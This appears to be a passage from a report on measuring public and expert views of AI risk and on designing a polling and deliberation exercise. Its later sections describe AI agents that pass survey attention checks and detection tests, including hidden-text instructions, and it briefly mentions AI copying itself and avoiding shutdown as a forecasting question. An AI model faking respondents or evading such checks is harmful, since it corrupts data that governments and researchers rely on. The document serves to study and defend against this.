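| Concern that AI could threaten human survival (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
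| Whether AI will make humanity extinct (Jain) | 27% think it likely |
| The voter's two most important issues (Jain) | 6% include AI |
| The country's top problem, in the person's own words (Gallup) | 1% name computers or technology |

Some worry about AI may be hidden in Gallup's other categories, but unemployment and jobs also got only 1 per cent in September. The results don't contradict each other, because people can worry about many things and still have only one top problem. The second and third rows are harder to reconcile. A quarter of all voters thought AI would probably end humanity but left it out of their top two issues. Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical until people see effects in their own lives. Or many of these voters may not mean "likely" the way a forecaster would.

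Asking people about one danger also makes it look more distinctive than it is. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 46 per cent of Americans said they were concerned about AI ending the human race, but at least four other possible causes of extinction worried more people.

### Answers made up on the spot

Some people who answer a poll question had no view on it before they were asked. In the 1960s, the political scientist Philip Converse called such answers non-attitudes, after he found that many people's answers to the same policy questions changed almost at random over the years. In the best-known demonstration, George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area about the Public Affairs Act of 1975. About a third gave an opinion, although there was no such law.

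Most people have never considered many of the questions in AI policy. In spring 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 US adults whether the federal government should block states from passing their own AI laws. Of these, 31 per cent were in favour, 40 per cent were against and 30 per cent were not sure. Without a "not sure" option, the opponents' nine-point lead would have become a tie if two thirds of the unsure had guessed "support" and the rest "oppose".

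The same survey suggests that people sometimes answer a forecasting question with a general feeling about AI. Respondents compared AI with professionals at 22 kinds of work, both now and in ten years. For translation, 47 per cent thought AI was already better than professionals, and 45 per cent thought it would be better in ten years. For software, the figures were 34 and 37 per cent. It's more likely that many respondents gave roughly the same answer twice than that they expect AI not to improve for a decade. They expected more change in driving, where the share rose from 14 to 22 per cent.

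Answers also depend on whom the question is about. In that survey, 61 per cent thought AI would affect society a lot, but only 19 per cent thought it would affect their own lives that much. Similarly, 64 per cent expected AI to reduce jobs in the country, but 41 per cent of employed people expected it to reduce jobs in their own industry. Answers about "society" probably reflect news coverage more, and personal experience less, than answers about people's own lives.

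### How wording moves the number

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five US surveys and found that negative views outnumbered positive ones in all of them. The size of the gap varied widely, partly because some surveys offered a middle answer. The table shows three of the five, plus the YouGov survey.

| Poll in 2026 | Choice offered | Negative | In between | Positive |
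|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June | More concerned or more excited | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Gallup, May | More harm or more good | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March | More harm or more good in daily life | 55% | Not offered | 34% |
| YouGov, spring | Negative or positive effects on society | 46% | 17% | 31% |

A newspaper could cite the Quinnipiac University Poll to report that most Americans think AI does more harm than good, or Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) to report that most don't. Gallup offered a middle answer and Quinnipiac didn't. Quinnipiac's negative share was 16 points higher and its positive share 25 points higher, so the middle probably contains more mild optimists than mild pessimists, though this comparison is rough because the questions differ in other ways. When Quinnipiac asked about concern and excitement separately, 80 per cent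 were concerned and 35 per cent were excited, so at least 15 per cent were both.

Comparing different companies' polls can't isolate the effect of wording, because the dates and samples differ too. A split-sample study isolates it by giving each wording to a randomly chosen part of the same sample, so any difference larger than chance must come from the wording. Pollsters use a similar method to cancel out the effect of answer order. For example, Pew Research Center (2026) shows "more excited" first to some people and "more concerned" first to others.

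The Forecasting Research Institute found a very large wording effect when it asked educated members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100. People who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5 per cent. Others answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing the odds of rare events such as being struck by lightning, and their median was 1 in 15 million. The first figure is 750,000 times the second. In a world of eight billion people, 5 per cent is equivalent to 400 million expected deaths, and 1 in 15 million to about 530.

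Neither figure is a good estimate of what the public believes. People who think extinction is possible but very unlikely may type "1" or "5" into a percentage box because those look like small numbers. The list of rare events pushes answers down by suggesting that the right one is close to the odds of a lightning strike. The comparison changed the format and the examples together, so it can't separate the two effects. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting on its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, thought that experts and superforecasters would be less affected, but acknowledged that there was very little research on forecasting low probabilities.

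Naming AI may also raise concern. In March 2026, 41 per cent of Americans told YouGov they were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. That is fewer than the 46 per cent who were concerned about AI in 2023, though anyone who fears AI should logically fear the wider category too. The surveys were three years apart, so the wording may not explain the whole difference, but concern about AI seems to have grown in between, at least on the left. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42 to 61 per cent among liberals and barely changed among conservatives, from 45 to 44 per cent. Both groups saw the same AI progress, so political loyalties probably influenced at least one of them.

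Even a well-worded survey can mislead if its sample is bad. Roser left out polls that use panels anyone can sign up for, citing one in which 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, 3 per cent agreed. YouGov also relies on people who sign up, so its small percentages deserve extra caution.

### Experts are affected too

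AI Impacts, a research group, regularly asks AI researchers when machines will be able to do everything that people can do. It asks a randomly chosen group for the year by which the chance will reach a given level, such as 50 per cent, and asks the rest for the chance that it will happen within a given number of years. The two questions should produce the same forecast, but the researchers who give probabilities consistently put the date later.

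Its 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers contained a larger discrepancy. The combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but did not give the same chance of all occupations becoming fully automatable until 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so it is hard to see why automating all occupations should take 69 years longer.

The researchers' risk estimates were inconsistent in the same way. The median researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Other researchers in the same survey estimated the chance that this would happen because people couldn't control advanced AI, and their median was 10 per cent. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Spelling out a cause seems to make a disaster easier to imagine. Anyone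 who quotes the median AI researcher on extinction therefore has to choose between the two figures.

### What LEAP's "23 per cent" meant

LEAP tried to make a vague question scorable by describing slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. It asked what percentage of its panellists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The average expert answered 23 per cent for rapid progress, but the Forecasting Research Institute's report originally presented this as a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress rather than a predicted share of panellists.

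titotal, a pseudonymous blogger who took up an objection by another forum user, Yarrow Bouchard, pointed out that these are different quantities. An election forecast shows the difference. A candidate whom forecasters expect to get 55 per cent of the vote may have a 90 per cent chance of winning. A footnote in the report described yet another question, about the probability of what panellists would choose.

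Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 23 per cent chance that progress will be rapid, but doesn't fully trust the panel. The table, adapted from titotal's example, gives this person's best answer to each question.

| Question | Assumption about the panel | Best answer |
|---|---|---|
| What is the chance that progress will be rapid? | None needed | 23% |
| What is the chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice? | 90% if progress is rapid, 20% if it isn't | 36% |
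| What percentage of the panel will choose "rapid"? | 49 of 57 people if progress is rapid, 13 of 57 if it isn't | 37% |

The second answer is 0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20, or about 36 per cent. The third is the average number of votes, 0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13, or about 21 of the 57, which is 37 per cent. An average is the right answer because LEAP scores the question by squared error. So someone who put the probability at 23 per cent would have answered LEAP's actual question perfectly by giving 37 per cent.

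Few respondents are likely to have done this calculation. The question and its scenarios ran to three and a half pages and did not end with a reminder of what LEAP was asking. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question. Some people probably gave their own probability and others a vote share, and nobody can tell who did which. So LEAP's finding that the public gave rapid progress 26 per cent and the experts gave it 23 is not evidence that the public expects faster progress.

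The institute corrected the report to state that the average expert expects 23 per cent of panellists to choose "rapid". It defended the design, arguing that nobody could score a direct question about rapid progress. Ezra Karger, its research director, added that a stubborn person might always call progress rapid, and that it is useful to know what such a person expects everyone else to say.

That second argument is weaker, because people with different views about AI and the panel can give the same answer. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-three chance of rapid progress, and trusts the panel completely, will answer 33 per cent. So will someone who is sure that progress will be slow but thinks panellists choose among the three scenarios at random. titotal suggests asking for the probability directly, then adding scorable questions about the panel. Karger's complaint that critics made too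 much of the error is also fair, since it affected one of 18 questions and the report's main findings had other support.

Bouchard also objected to the scenarios. Even the "slow" one included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by 2030, while Metaculus forecasters didn't expect a reliable general household robot until 2032. Anyone who expected less progress still had to choose "slow" as the best match, and including so much progress in the slow scenario may have made the faster ones seem more plausible. Other respondents told the institute that the slow scenario had already happened, so panellists disagreed about the present as well as the future.

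### Why months of argument changed few minds

Estimates of catastrophe are even harder to check. The 2022 tournament asked superforecasters and experts to estimate the chance of various disasters by 2100. The table gives their median estimates. A catastrophe here means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
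| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The tournament paid people for persuading others, but few changed their minds. Several participants later blamed the format. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies, by which time the discussion had lost momentum. They also recalled working with a dozen mostly anonymous users. Another participant thought comment threads were a poor place for such a complicated argument and wanted calls instead. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

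The institute then tried a more intensive method, an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, worked for eight weeks in 2023 with 11 experts who were worried about AI. They read background material, argued online and met on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried expert spent 31.

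Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Little of this small convergence came from the discussion. Six of the worried experts lowered their estimates, three of them because politicians and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

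Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore looked for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change people's minds. For any crux, a person's current estimate must equal the average of the estimates they expect to have later, weighted by how likely each outcome is. In one of their examples, a worried person starts at 25 per cent and thinks an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening. If it happens, the estimate will fall to 6.2 per cent, and if it doesn't, it will rise to 29.7. The weighted average is 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25 per cent.

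One of the best cruxes was whether independent testers would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Nothing the groups expected to learn by 2030 would therefore resolve much of their disagreement.

The groups' forecasts were much closer over a longer period. Both thought there was about a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, including a large fall in population or well-being, and the worried group gave 40 per cent. They differed mainly on speed. The median worried expert expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and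 the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

This disagreement rested on different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The worried experts started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived, and were more willing to follow a chain of reasoning to an unfamiliar conclusion. Neither approach is plainly a mistake, and more facts about current AI systems wouldn't settle which one suits this question.

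### Can a good record identify the right group?

On the tournament questions that have resolved, short-run accuracy did not predict beliefs about long-run risk, and the most accurate forecasters disagreed about it. This fits an earlier finding from the same tournament that the most and least worried participants agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run questions. If both groups made similar forecasts for 2025, we can't use the events of 2025 to tell which group is right about 2100.

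As a substitute for a track record, the institute also measured how well people predicted each other's forecasts. The participants who did this best gave lower estimates of every kind of catastrophe. But the method may favor people with typical views, because people tend to assume that others think as they do. Someone with an unusually high estimate will therefore often misjudge the group, even if the estimate is right.

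Without outcomes, researchers also have no way to choose a rule for combining the forecasts. The plain mean of 0.12 and 20 per cent is about 10 per cent, while the geometric mean of their odds gives 1.7 per cent. On ordinary questions, researchers would pick whichever rule had worked better in the past. Here, any single figure an analyst reports depends mostly on which rule they chose.

### Whose judgement should count?

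The case for deferring to experts is that they understand how AI systems work and can explain how a disaster might happen. They also gave much higher probabilities than superforecasters to the AI results that occurred by 2025. But people who already think AI is dangerous are more likely to become experts on its dangers. In the tournament, about 42 per cent of the experts and 9 per cent of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes AI risk very seriously. The worried group in the adversarial collaboration came through referrals from that movement and from the project's funder. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence.

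Superforecasters are generalists with no career invested in the answer, and they have shown that they can turn evidence into sensible probabilities. They are used to checking how often similar things have happened before, which helps keep them from being swayed by a persuasive story. But they earned their records on questions that resolved within about two years. Nobody has a record on century-long questions, and there are no earlier cases of a species building machines more capable than itself. A rule such as "the world usually changes slowly" does well in most years but fails in years of rapid change, which are the ones that matter here.

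Both arguments about the probability have force, but they don't settle it. Neither the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent nor the experts' 3 per cent should be treated as a correction of the other. The public's estimates deserve the least weight, because a change of format can move them by a factor of 750,000.

The democratic argument for giving the public a say doesn't depend on the public being good at forecasting. Even if everybody agreed on the probability of harm, someone would have to decide whether the benefits of AI are worth the risk, and expertise in machine learning doesn't give anyone the authority to make that decision. The people who would bear the risk have a claim to decide whether to accept it.

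Concern combines how likely people think an outcome is with how bad it would be, so a survey of concern doesn't measure probability. Many sceptics in the adversarial collaboration found their own low estimates worryingly high, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". If a catastrophe killed nearly everyone, a 0.12 per cent chance of it would be equivalent to about 10 million deaths on average. Such a sceptic could truthfully join the 73 per cent of Americans who told Quinnipiac they were concerned, alongside someone who puts the chance at 20 per cent.

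Polls can provide evidence for the democratic argument. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 86 per cent of Americans said AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. That question at least included a drawback. But answers about policy can also be non-attitudes, which is one reason for deliberative polls. A national poll also leaves out people in other countries and people not yet born, who would bear much of the same risk.

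### Dread, control and death counts

The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues showed in the 1970s and 1980s that when lay people and experts disagree about a risk, they may not be estimating the same thing. They asked several groups to rank 30 activities and technologies from most to least risky. College students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, both put nuclear power first, while a group of risk experts put it 20th. The experts put motor vehicles first and X-rays seventh, while the League's members put X-rays 22nd.

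The experts' rankings closely followed the number of deaths each activity caused in a year. The lay rankings didn't, and mistaken estimates of deaths don't fully explain why. The League's members and the students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30 items, even though they estimated that it would cause the fewest deaths in an average year.

Slovic found that lay ratings of risk followed two broad qualities. One was dread, which combined fear with a lack of control, the potential to kill many people at once and an unfair division of risks and benefits. The other was how new, invisible or poorly understood the danger was. Car crashes score low on both, although they kill far more people than nuclear power stations do. The number of deaths in an average year doesn't capture these qualities, and it is a poor guide to the danger of a technology whose worst year could be thousands of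 times worse than its average one.

Advanced AI plausibly scores high on both qualities, which may explain why so many people worry about it before it has killed many people. People also seem to value human control even when accuracy doesn't favour it. A Quinnipiac University Poll asked people to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Only 3 per cent wanted to rely on the tool alone, 81 per cent wanted both, and 14 per cent preferred the human alone. Those who wanted both may have thought that two readers would catch more errors than one, but those who preferred the human alone were giving up accuracy for something else.

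Critics of this way of judging risk reply that dread can cause deaths. A country that rejects nuclear power and burns coal instead will probably lose more people to air pollution than reactors would have killed. This objection is strong when deaths from both options are well measured, because people who dread the safer option can see how many more deaths their choice would cause. Nobody has such measurements for AI catastrophe, so an expert who tells the public that its dread is out of proportion is relying on a probability that other experts estimate to be more than a hundred times higher or lower.

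## How should a poll or public deliberation on AI risk be designed?

The organiser should collect everyone's private answers before anyone sees a briefing, a running tally or another person's opinion, and then measure how the answers change. Participants should be a random sample, because AI programs now answer some online surveys and campaigners can flood an open consultation. Nobody seems to have tested all the steps below together, but experiments support most of them separately.

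### Forecasts, values and policy choices

Suppose a government is considering a law that would require AI companies to pass an independent safety test before releasing a new model, delaying each release by six months. A vote on the law would mix people's forecasts with how much risk they will tolerate, so the organiser asks about each separately.

| Kind of question | Example | Who should answer |
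|---|---|---|
| Forecast | How many serious AI incidents will the regulator record next year? | Specialists and superforecasters, with a trend rule beside them; the public for comparison |
| Value judgement | How many serious incidents a year would be acceptable in return for getting new models six months sooner? | The public |
| Policy choice | Should the law pass? | The public, after seeing the forecasts |

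Specialists have forecast AI progress slightly better than the public, and neither group has clearly beaten a rule that extrapolates past trends. The public's forecasts are still worth collecting because they show what people had in mind when they chose a policy. The public should decide how much risk to accept.

The organiser can make the policy question less dependent on any one forecast by showing each person one of three forecasts, chosen at random, and asking whether they would support the law if that forecast were right. Suppose support is 45 per cent among people shown a forecast of 2 serious incidents a year, 60 per cent among those shown 10 and 80 per cent among those shown 50. If forecasters later cut their estimate from 10 to 2, the government will already know that support would probably fall below half. Each percentage comes from only a third of the sample, so it is less precise.

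The same method works when nobody can score forecasts of a catastrophe. Asking the public for the chance of human extinction is nearly useless, since changing the format moved the median answer by a factor of 750,000. Asking which precautions people would accept if the chance were 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 10, at least gives a government a preference it can use.

### One day with 600 people

1. The organiser writes to randomly chosen addresses and invites one adult from each to spend a paid day at one of ten venues, with 60 people at each. The letter offers a day on two public issues, AI and road safety, so that it doesn't attract only people with strong views on AI.

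2. On arrival, everyone answers the questions alone, on a tablet with no internet connection. These are the only answers that nobody else in the room has influenced. Half the people get one wording and half another, and the tablet shuffles the order of the options, because wording can turn a minority into a majority. There is a "not sure" option, since many people have never considered the question. For forecasts, people give a lowest and highest plausible figure before their best guess, a format that helped in Dalkey's experiments.

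3. Nobody sees any totals until the last venue has finished, including moderators and journalists. Otherwise the early venues' totals could sway the later ones, as visible votes did in Frey and van de Rijt's experiment.

4. A computer divides the people at each venue at random. Thirty read a briefing and discuss AI, 15 read the briefing but discuss road safety, and 15 discuss road safety and read nothing about AI. Across the country that makes 300, 150 and 150 people. Dividing them after they arrive avoids the mismatch between participants and controls at Meta's 2023 forum.

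5. Two teams that disagree about the law each write a balanced briefing, and half of the readers get each one. Both briefings include the specialists' median forecast, its spread and the trend rule's forecast.

6. The 30 people who discuss AI sit in six groups of five, chosen at random, because like-minded groups become more extreme. Each group sees its members' first answers without names, and a sentence of reasons for each. The reasons can reveal a fact that others can check, or show that someone misread the question.

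7. For a forecast, the group breaks the problem into parts, such as the number of companies running advanced models and the incidents to expect from each. It then tries to agree on a figure, because the average of four small groups' agreed answers beat the average of 1,400 separate guesses. Nobody has to agree on values or policy.

8. In the afternoon, all 600 people answer the same questions again, alone and in the wording they had in the morning, since some may have agreed aloud only to please their group.

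9. The organiser combines the answers by a rule published beforehand, because researchers who choose a rule after seeing the results can pick a flattering one. For forecasts it is the median, which careless answers barely move. For values and policy it is a plain percentage, weighted only to match the population, since values have no accuracy record.

10. The organiser publishes every first and second answer without names, along with the wordings and briefings. The spread of the first answers is the better guide to how uncertain people are, because discussion narrows the second.

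Publishing raw answers also makes fraud easier to catch. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) reports that Wedgewood Polls admitted in October 2026 that it had been inventing survey data. Major American poll averages had already included its figures. The firm confessed after FiftyPlusOne, which compiles such averages, examined its raw data and asked it to comment.

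### How much are 600 answers worth?

For a percentage near 50, the usual margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25/*n*), where *n* is the number of independent answers. The 600 first answers are independent, so their margin is 4 percentage points.

Answers given after a discussion are no longer independent, because people in the same group have heard the same arguments. If the correlation between their answers, called the intra-group correlation, is 0.2, the formula for averaging correlated answers gives the average of a group of five a variance of

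*s*²(0.2 + 0.8/5) = 0.36*s*²,

where *s* is the typical spread of individual answers. If all 600 people discussed AI, in 120 groups of five, the overall average would have a variance of 0.36*s*²/120, which is *s*²/333. The 600 answers would be worth about 333 independent ones, and the margin would be 5.4 points.

| Answers | People | Worth in independent answers | Margin, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
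| First answers | 600 | 600 | 4.0 |
| Second answers, if all 600 discussed in groups of five | 600 | 333 | 5.4 |
| Second answers, if all 600 discussed in groups of ten | 600 | 214 | 6.7 |
| Second answers of the 300 who discuss AI | 300 | 167 | 7.6 |
| Second answers of the 150 who only read the briefing | 150 | 150 | 8.0 |

The figure of 0.2 is an assumption, and the organiser can replace it with an estimate from the second answers.

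The design measures the effect of discussion less precisely. The difference between people who discussed AI and people who only read about it has a margin of error of √(7.6² + 8.0²), or about 11 points. Comparing how much each person's answers changed, instead of their final answers, removes differences that already existed in the morning. If people's first and second answers have a correlation of 0.7, this reduces the margin to about 8.5 points. The design would probably detect shifts as large as the 12 to 15 points in Tessler and colleagues' virtual citizens' assembly, but it could easily miss one of 5 points. Halving the margin would take four times as many people.

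None of these margins accounts for a slanted briefing, or for worried people being more willing to attend. They also measure only how closely the sample matches the public, whose forecast may be wrong.

### Did people learn or copy?

The organiser can test for copying by adding a few questions with known answers, such as how many serious incidents the regulator recorded last year. Suppose the answer is 40 and a group of five starts with an average estimate of 50. The table shows what might happen if each member moved halfway to that average, and if they learned from each other instead.

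| First answer | Second answer if people copy | Second answer if people learn |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 30 |
| 35 | 42.5 | 37 |
| 40 | 45 | 40 |
| 70 | 60 | 50 |
| 95 | 72.5 | 58 |
| Average: 50 | 50 | 43 |

Participants' answers bunch together during deliberation whether or not they learn anything, so a narrower spread isn't evidence of learning. Their average answer moves towards the truth only if they learn.

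A second sign is whether people who began with accurate answers changed them less. The analyst has to compare people who started equally far from their group's average, as Becker and colleagues did, because that distance also affects how much people move. In the copying column, the person who started at 40 moved by only 5 and the person who started at 95 moved by 22.5 because the second person was further from the average.

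Value questions have no correct answer, so the organiser has to compare how opinions shifted across groups. If groups move in opposite directions, that suggests members are conforming to their own group. If nearly all 60 groups move the same way, that suggests the cause is either the briefing or an argument that persuaded people in every group. Comparing groups that read different briefings helps to tell these two causes apart.

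Groups that start with extreme averages also tend to drift back towards the middle by chance. To measure this drift, the analyst can sort the 150 people who only read the briefing into 30 imaginary groups of five. Discussion has had an effect only if the real groups changed in ways that the imaginary ones didn't.

Organizers could also count how many people gave a second answer that exactly matches the median or agreed figure their group saw. Some will match by accident because they chose a round number, and the match rate among people who only read the briefing shows how many to expect. A short private questionnaire three months later would show which changes lasted.

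### Survey answers written by AI

Online polls are cheaper than a day at ten venues, but most use opt-in panels, which anyone can join for small payments. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI program that takes surveys as an invented person. It keeps track of its earlier answers, types with plausible mistakes and simulates a reading speed that suits the person's education. It passed 99.8 per cent of 6,000 trials of the attention checks that researchers use to catch careless respondents.

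Westwood calculated that 10 to 52 such respondents would have been enough to change which candidate led in seven national polls before the 2024 US presidential election. Those polls were very close and averaged about 1,600 people. A larger lead is harder to overturn, but in a poll of 600, about 50 fake answers would turn a nine-point lead into a tie. In YouGov's poll on whether the federal government should block state AI laws, opponents led by nine points.

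In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried 12 tests for detecting AI programs on 211 people who answered in person and on several AI programs. Five tests caught many of the programs while almost never flagging a real person. These included checks for unnatural typing and for obedience to instructions in transparent text that only a machine would read. The researchers then ran the survey on seven online platforms. On Prolific, the best platform, 6 per cent of respondents failed at least one of the five tests, compared with 41 per cent on the version of Amazon's Mechanical Turk that they used and 2.4 per cent of the people tested in person.

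The suspect answers also changed a result about AI itself. Respondents who failed the tests rated using AI to complete surveys as much more ethical than those who passed did. The average rating on Mechanical Turk was 2.33, compared with 0.86 in person. Without the suspect answers, it fell to 1.22, which was statistically indistinguishable from the in-person average.

Only one program always escaped detection, and its designer had known all the tests in advance. It took 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it couldn't earn money. That should deter people who take surveys for the payment, but it may not deter someone who wants to influence a law. Fifty completed surveys would cost about $310, although the attacker would also need to know the tests and have 50 accounts on the panel.

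Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reply to Westwood* that the hardest part of faking survey respondents with AI is maintaining the accounts, because keeping up a believable identity on a platform that tracks its members over time is much harder than completing a survey that someone has handed to the AI program, which is what Westwood showed. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a Prolific-funded study that found signs of AI in fewer than 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and in about 16 per cent of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Westwood objected that outsiders can't check Prolific's detection tool.

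Both sides agree that Mechanical Turk is the worst source of respondents, and that people who answer dishonestly for money are currently a bigger problem than AI. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, researcher Leib Litman says he invited respondents who looked like bots to video interviews and found people in other countries who often spoke little English.

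Screening out bogus respondents helps only partly. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, analysed an opt-in survey of 11,114 US adults, 10 per cent of whom claimed to have visited the International Space Station. Removing people who fell for trap questions, such as the one about the space station, improved the data. Keeping only people who matched a voter register made the data slightly worse, because it removed many honest people who didn't want to give their address. Trap questions catch careless people better than they catch AI, since Westwood's AI program never claimed to have done anything impossible.

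A random sample avoids most bogus respondents because nobody can volunteer for it, and Mercer considers samples recruited offline at random "generally immune" to them. YouGov's online polls seemed to show that churchgoing was reviving in Britain, especially among the young, until the firm admitted that the data contained potentially fraudulent answers (Lamb, *No miraculous rebirth of UK churchgoing, polling firm admits*). In NatCen's *No revival in sight*, a survey of randomly chosen addresses found that weekly attendance at Christian services fell from 8 per cent of adults in 2018 to 5 per cent in 2025. The charity that had commissioned YouGov said it couldn't see the systems that detect false respondents, according to The Tablet's *Bible Society pulls flawed ‘Quiet Revival’ report*. Anyone who commissions a poll on AI should therefore make access to those checks a condition of the contract.

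Randomly selected participants can still ask a chatbot what to say. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a pilot study on Prolific in which 45 per cent of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open question. Copying is a warning sign of AI use but doesn't prove it. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) found that telling people not to use AI had less impact than other measures, and recommends tracking keystrokes. A simpler solution is to have participants answer under supervision on a tablet without internet access.

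### Organised campaigns in open consultations

Governments often invite anyone to comment on a proposed law. When the UK health department consulted the public on smoking and vaping in 2023, it received 118,756 responses and classified 90,835 of them, or 76 per cent, as coming from bots, according to University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026). Almost all of those responses opposed restrictions on disposable vapes, while four out of five of the remaining respondents supported them. If all the remaining respondents answered that question, counting the bots would have cut support from 80 per cent to about 19 per cent.

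The attack was probably simple. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) adds that the suspect responses contained only multiple-choice answers, nearly all to just three questions. The researchers couldn't check the department's classification or identify the sender. Today's AI programs could write a different comment for each invented citizen, and the text alone might not give them away. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) found that detectors could easily spot simple uses of AI but did little better than chance when a program imitated a whole person. Signs in the program's behaviour were more useful.

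Campaigns can also work through real people. Davey (2023), in *Quarter of submissions from vape users to Australian inquiry parrot text*, reported that 26 per cent of individual responses to an Australian consultation on vaping contained template text from a campaign led by the tobacco and vaping industry. Bot detectors would not filter out these responses, and ignoring them would be wrong, since the people who sent them presumably agreed with them. But copies of a letter add no new arguments, and they don't show how common the view is among people who never received the template.

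A large response to a consultation can be sincere. An opinion piece in The Critic about a European consultation on vape taxes points out that people respond when a rule affects their daily lives, and that 4.6 million responded to a 2018 consultation on daylight saving time. A consultation on AI could also draw many sincere replies from, say, illustrators who have lost work, but the number of replies would still be little evidence of what everyone else thinks.

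A government that uses an open consultation only to collect arguments and facts, not to count support, doesn't have to judge who is sincere. The teams writing the briefings can read every distinct argument, whether one person sent it or 90,000 did, and the people in the random sample can then weigh them. The UK health department asked respondents about links to the tobacco industry, and 307 disclosed them, according to a minister's answer on Parallel Parliament. A consultation on AI could ask the same about links to AI companies and campaign groups, though only honest respondents would disclose them.

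### Costs and objections

The strongest practical objection to a day of discussion is the cost. Paying 600 people $150 each would cost $90,000 before travel, rooms and moderators. Good polling is getting more expensive even without discussion. Dimock (2026) notes in *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls* that rising costs have led to fewer high-quality polls relative to cheap opt-in ones.

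An organiser with less money could drop the discussion and interview a random sample of 600 people once, keeping the private answers and the split wording. That would measure current opinion with a 4-point margin of error, which is often all a newspaper or ministry needs. Polling AI-generated respondents would be cheaper still, but *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) found that they tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look nearly universal.

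Many people will refuse to come. At the 39 per cent acceptance rate of the 2023 forum, the organiser would need to send about 1,540 invitations, but if only one person in 20 accepts a letter from a stranger, it would take 12,000. Weighting won't make up for the absence of people who find AI boring. The organiser can partly address this by sending a card with two of the questions to everyone who refuses, then comparing their answers with the first answers of those who came. Some participants will leave at lunchtime. The organiser should still ask them for a second answer, by phone if necessary, because leaving them out would make the groups unequal again.

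Comparing two briefings shows whether participants' opinions depend on who wrote the briefing, but both teams of writers may share an assumption, such as that the law is the only option. A sponsor can also shape the result by choosing the questions, even if the briefings are fair. Asking the sponsor's critics to add questions, and people with no stake to check the wording, reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Each extra briefing also makes the groups smaller. With two, only 150 of the people who discuss AI read each one, so a modest difference in opinion between the groups could be due to chance.

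While the totals are hidden, participants can't use other people's answers to improve their own, although the discussion partly makes up for this. They also can't see whether their side is losing, and some may suspect the organiser of altering the count. To address that suspicion, the organiser can announce the publication date in advance and lodge a copy of the first answers with an independent body before the discussions start. Anyone could then check that the published file matches the copy.

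People who have spent a day studying AI no longer resemble the voters who will judge the law, which is a good reason to publish their answers from before and after the discussion. If support among participants rises from 45 per cent in the morning to 65 per cent after they discuss AI, the government has learned that the law is likely to be unpopular until someone explains it, and roughly how much a good explanation might help.
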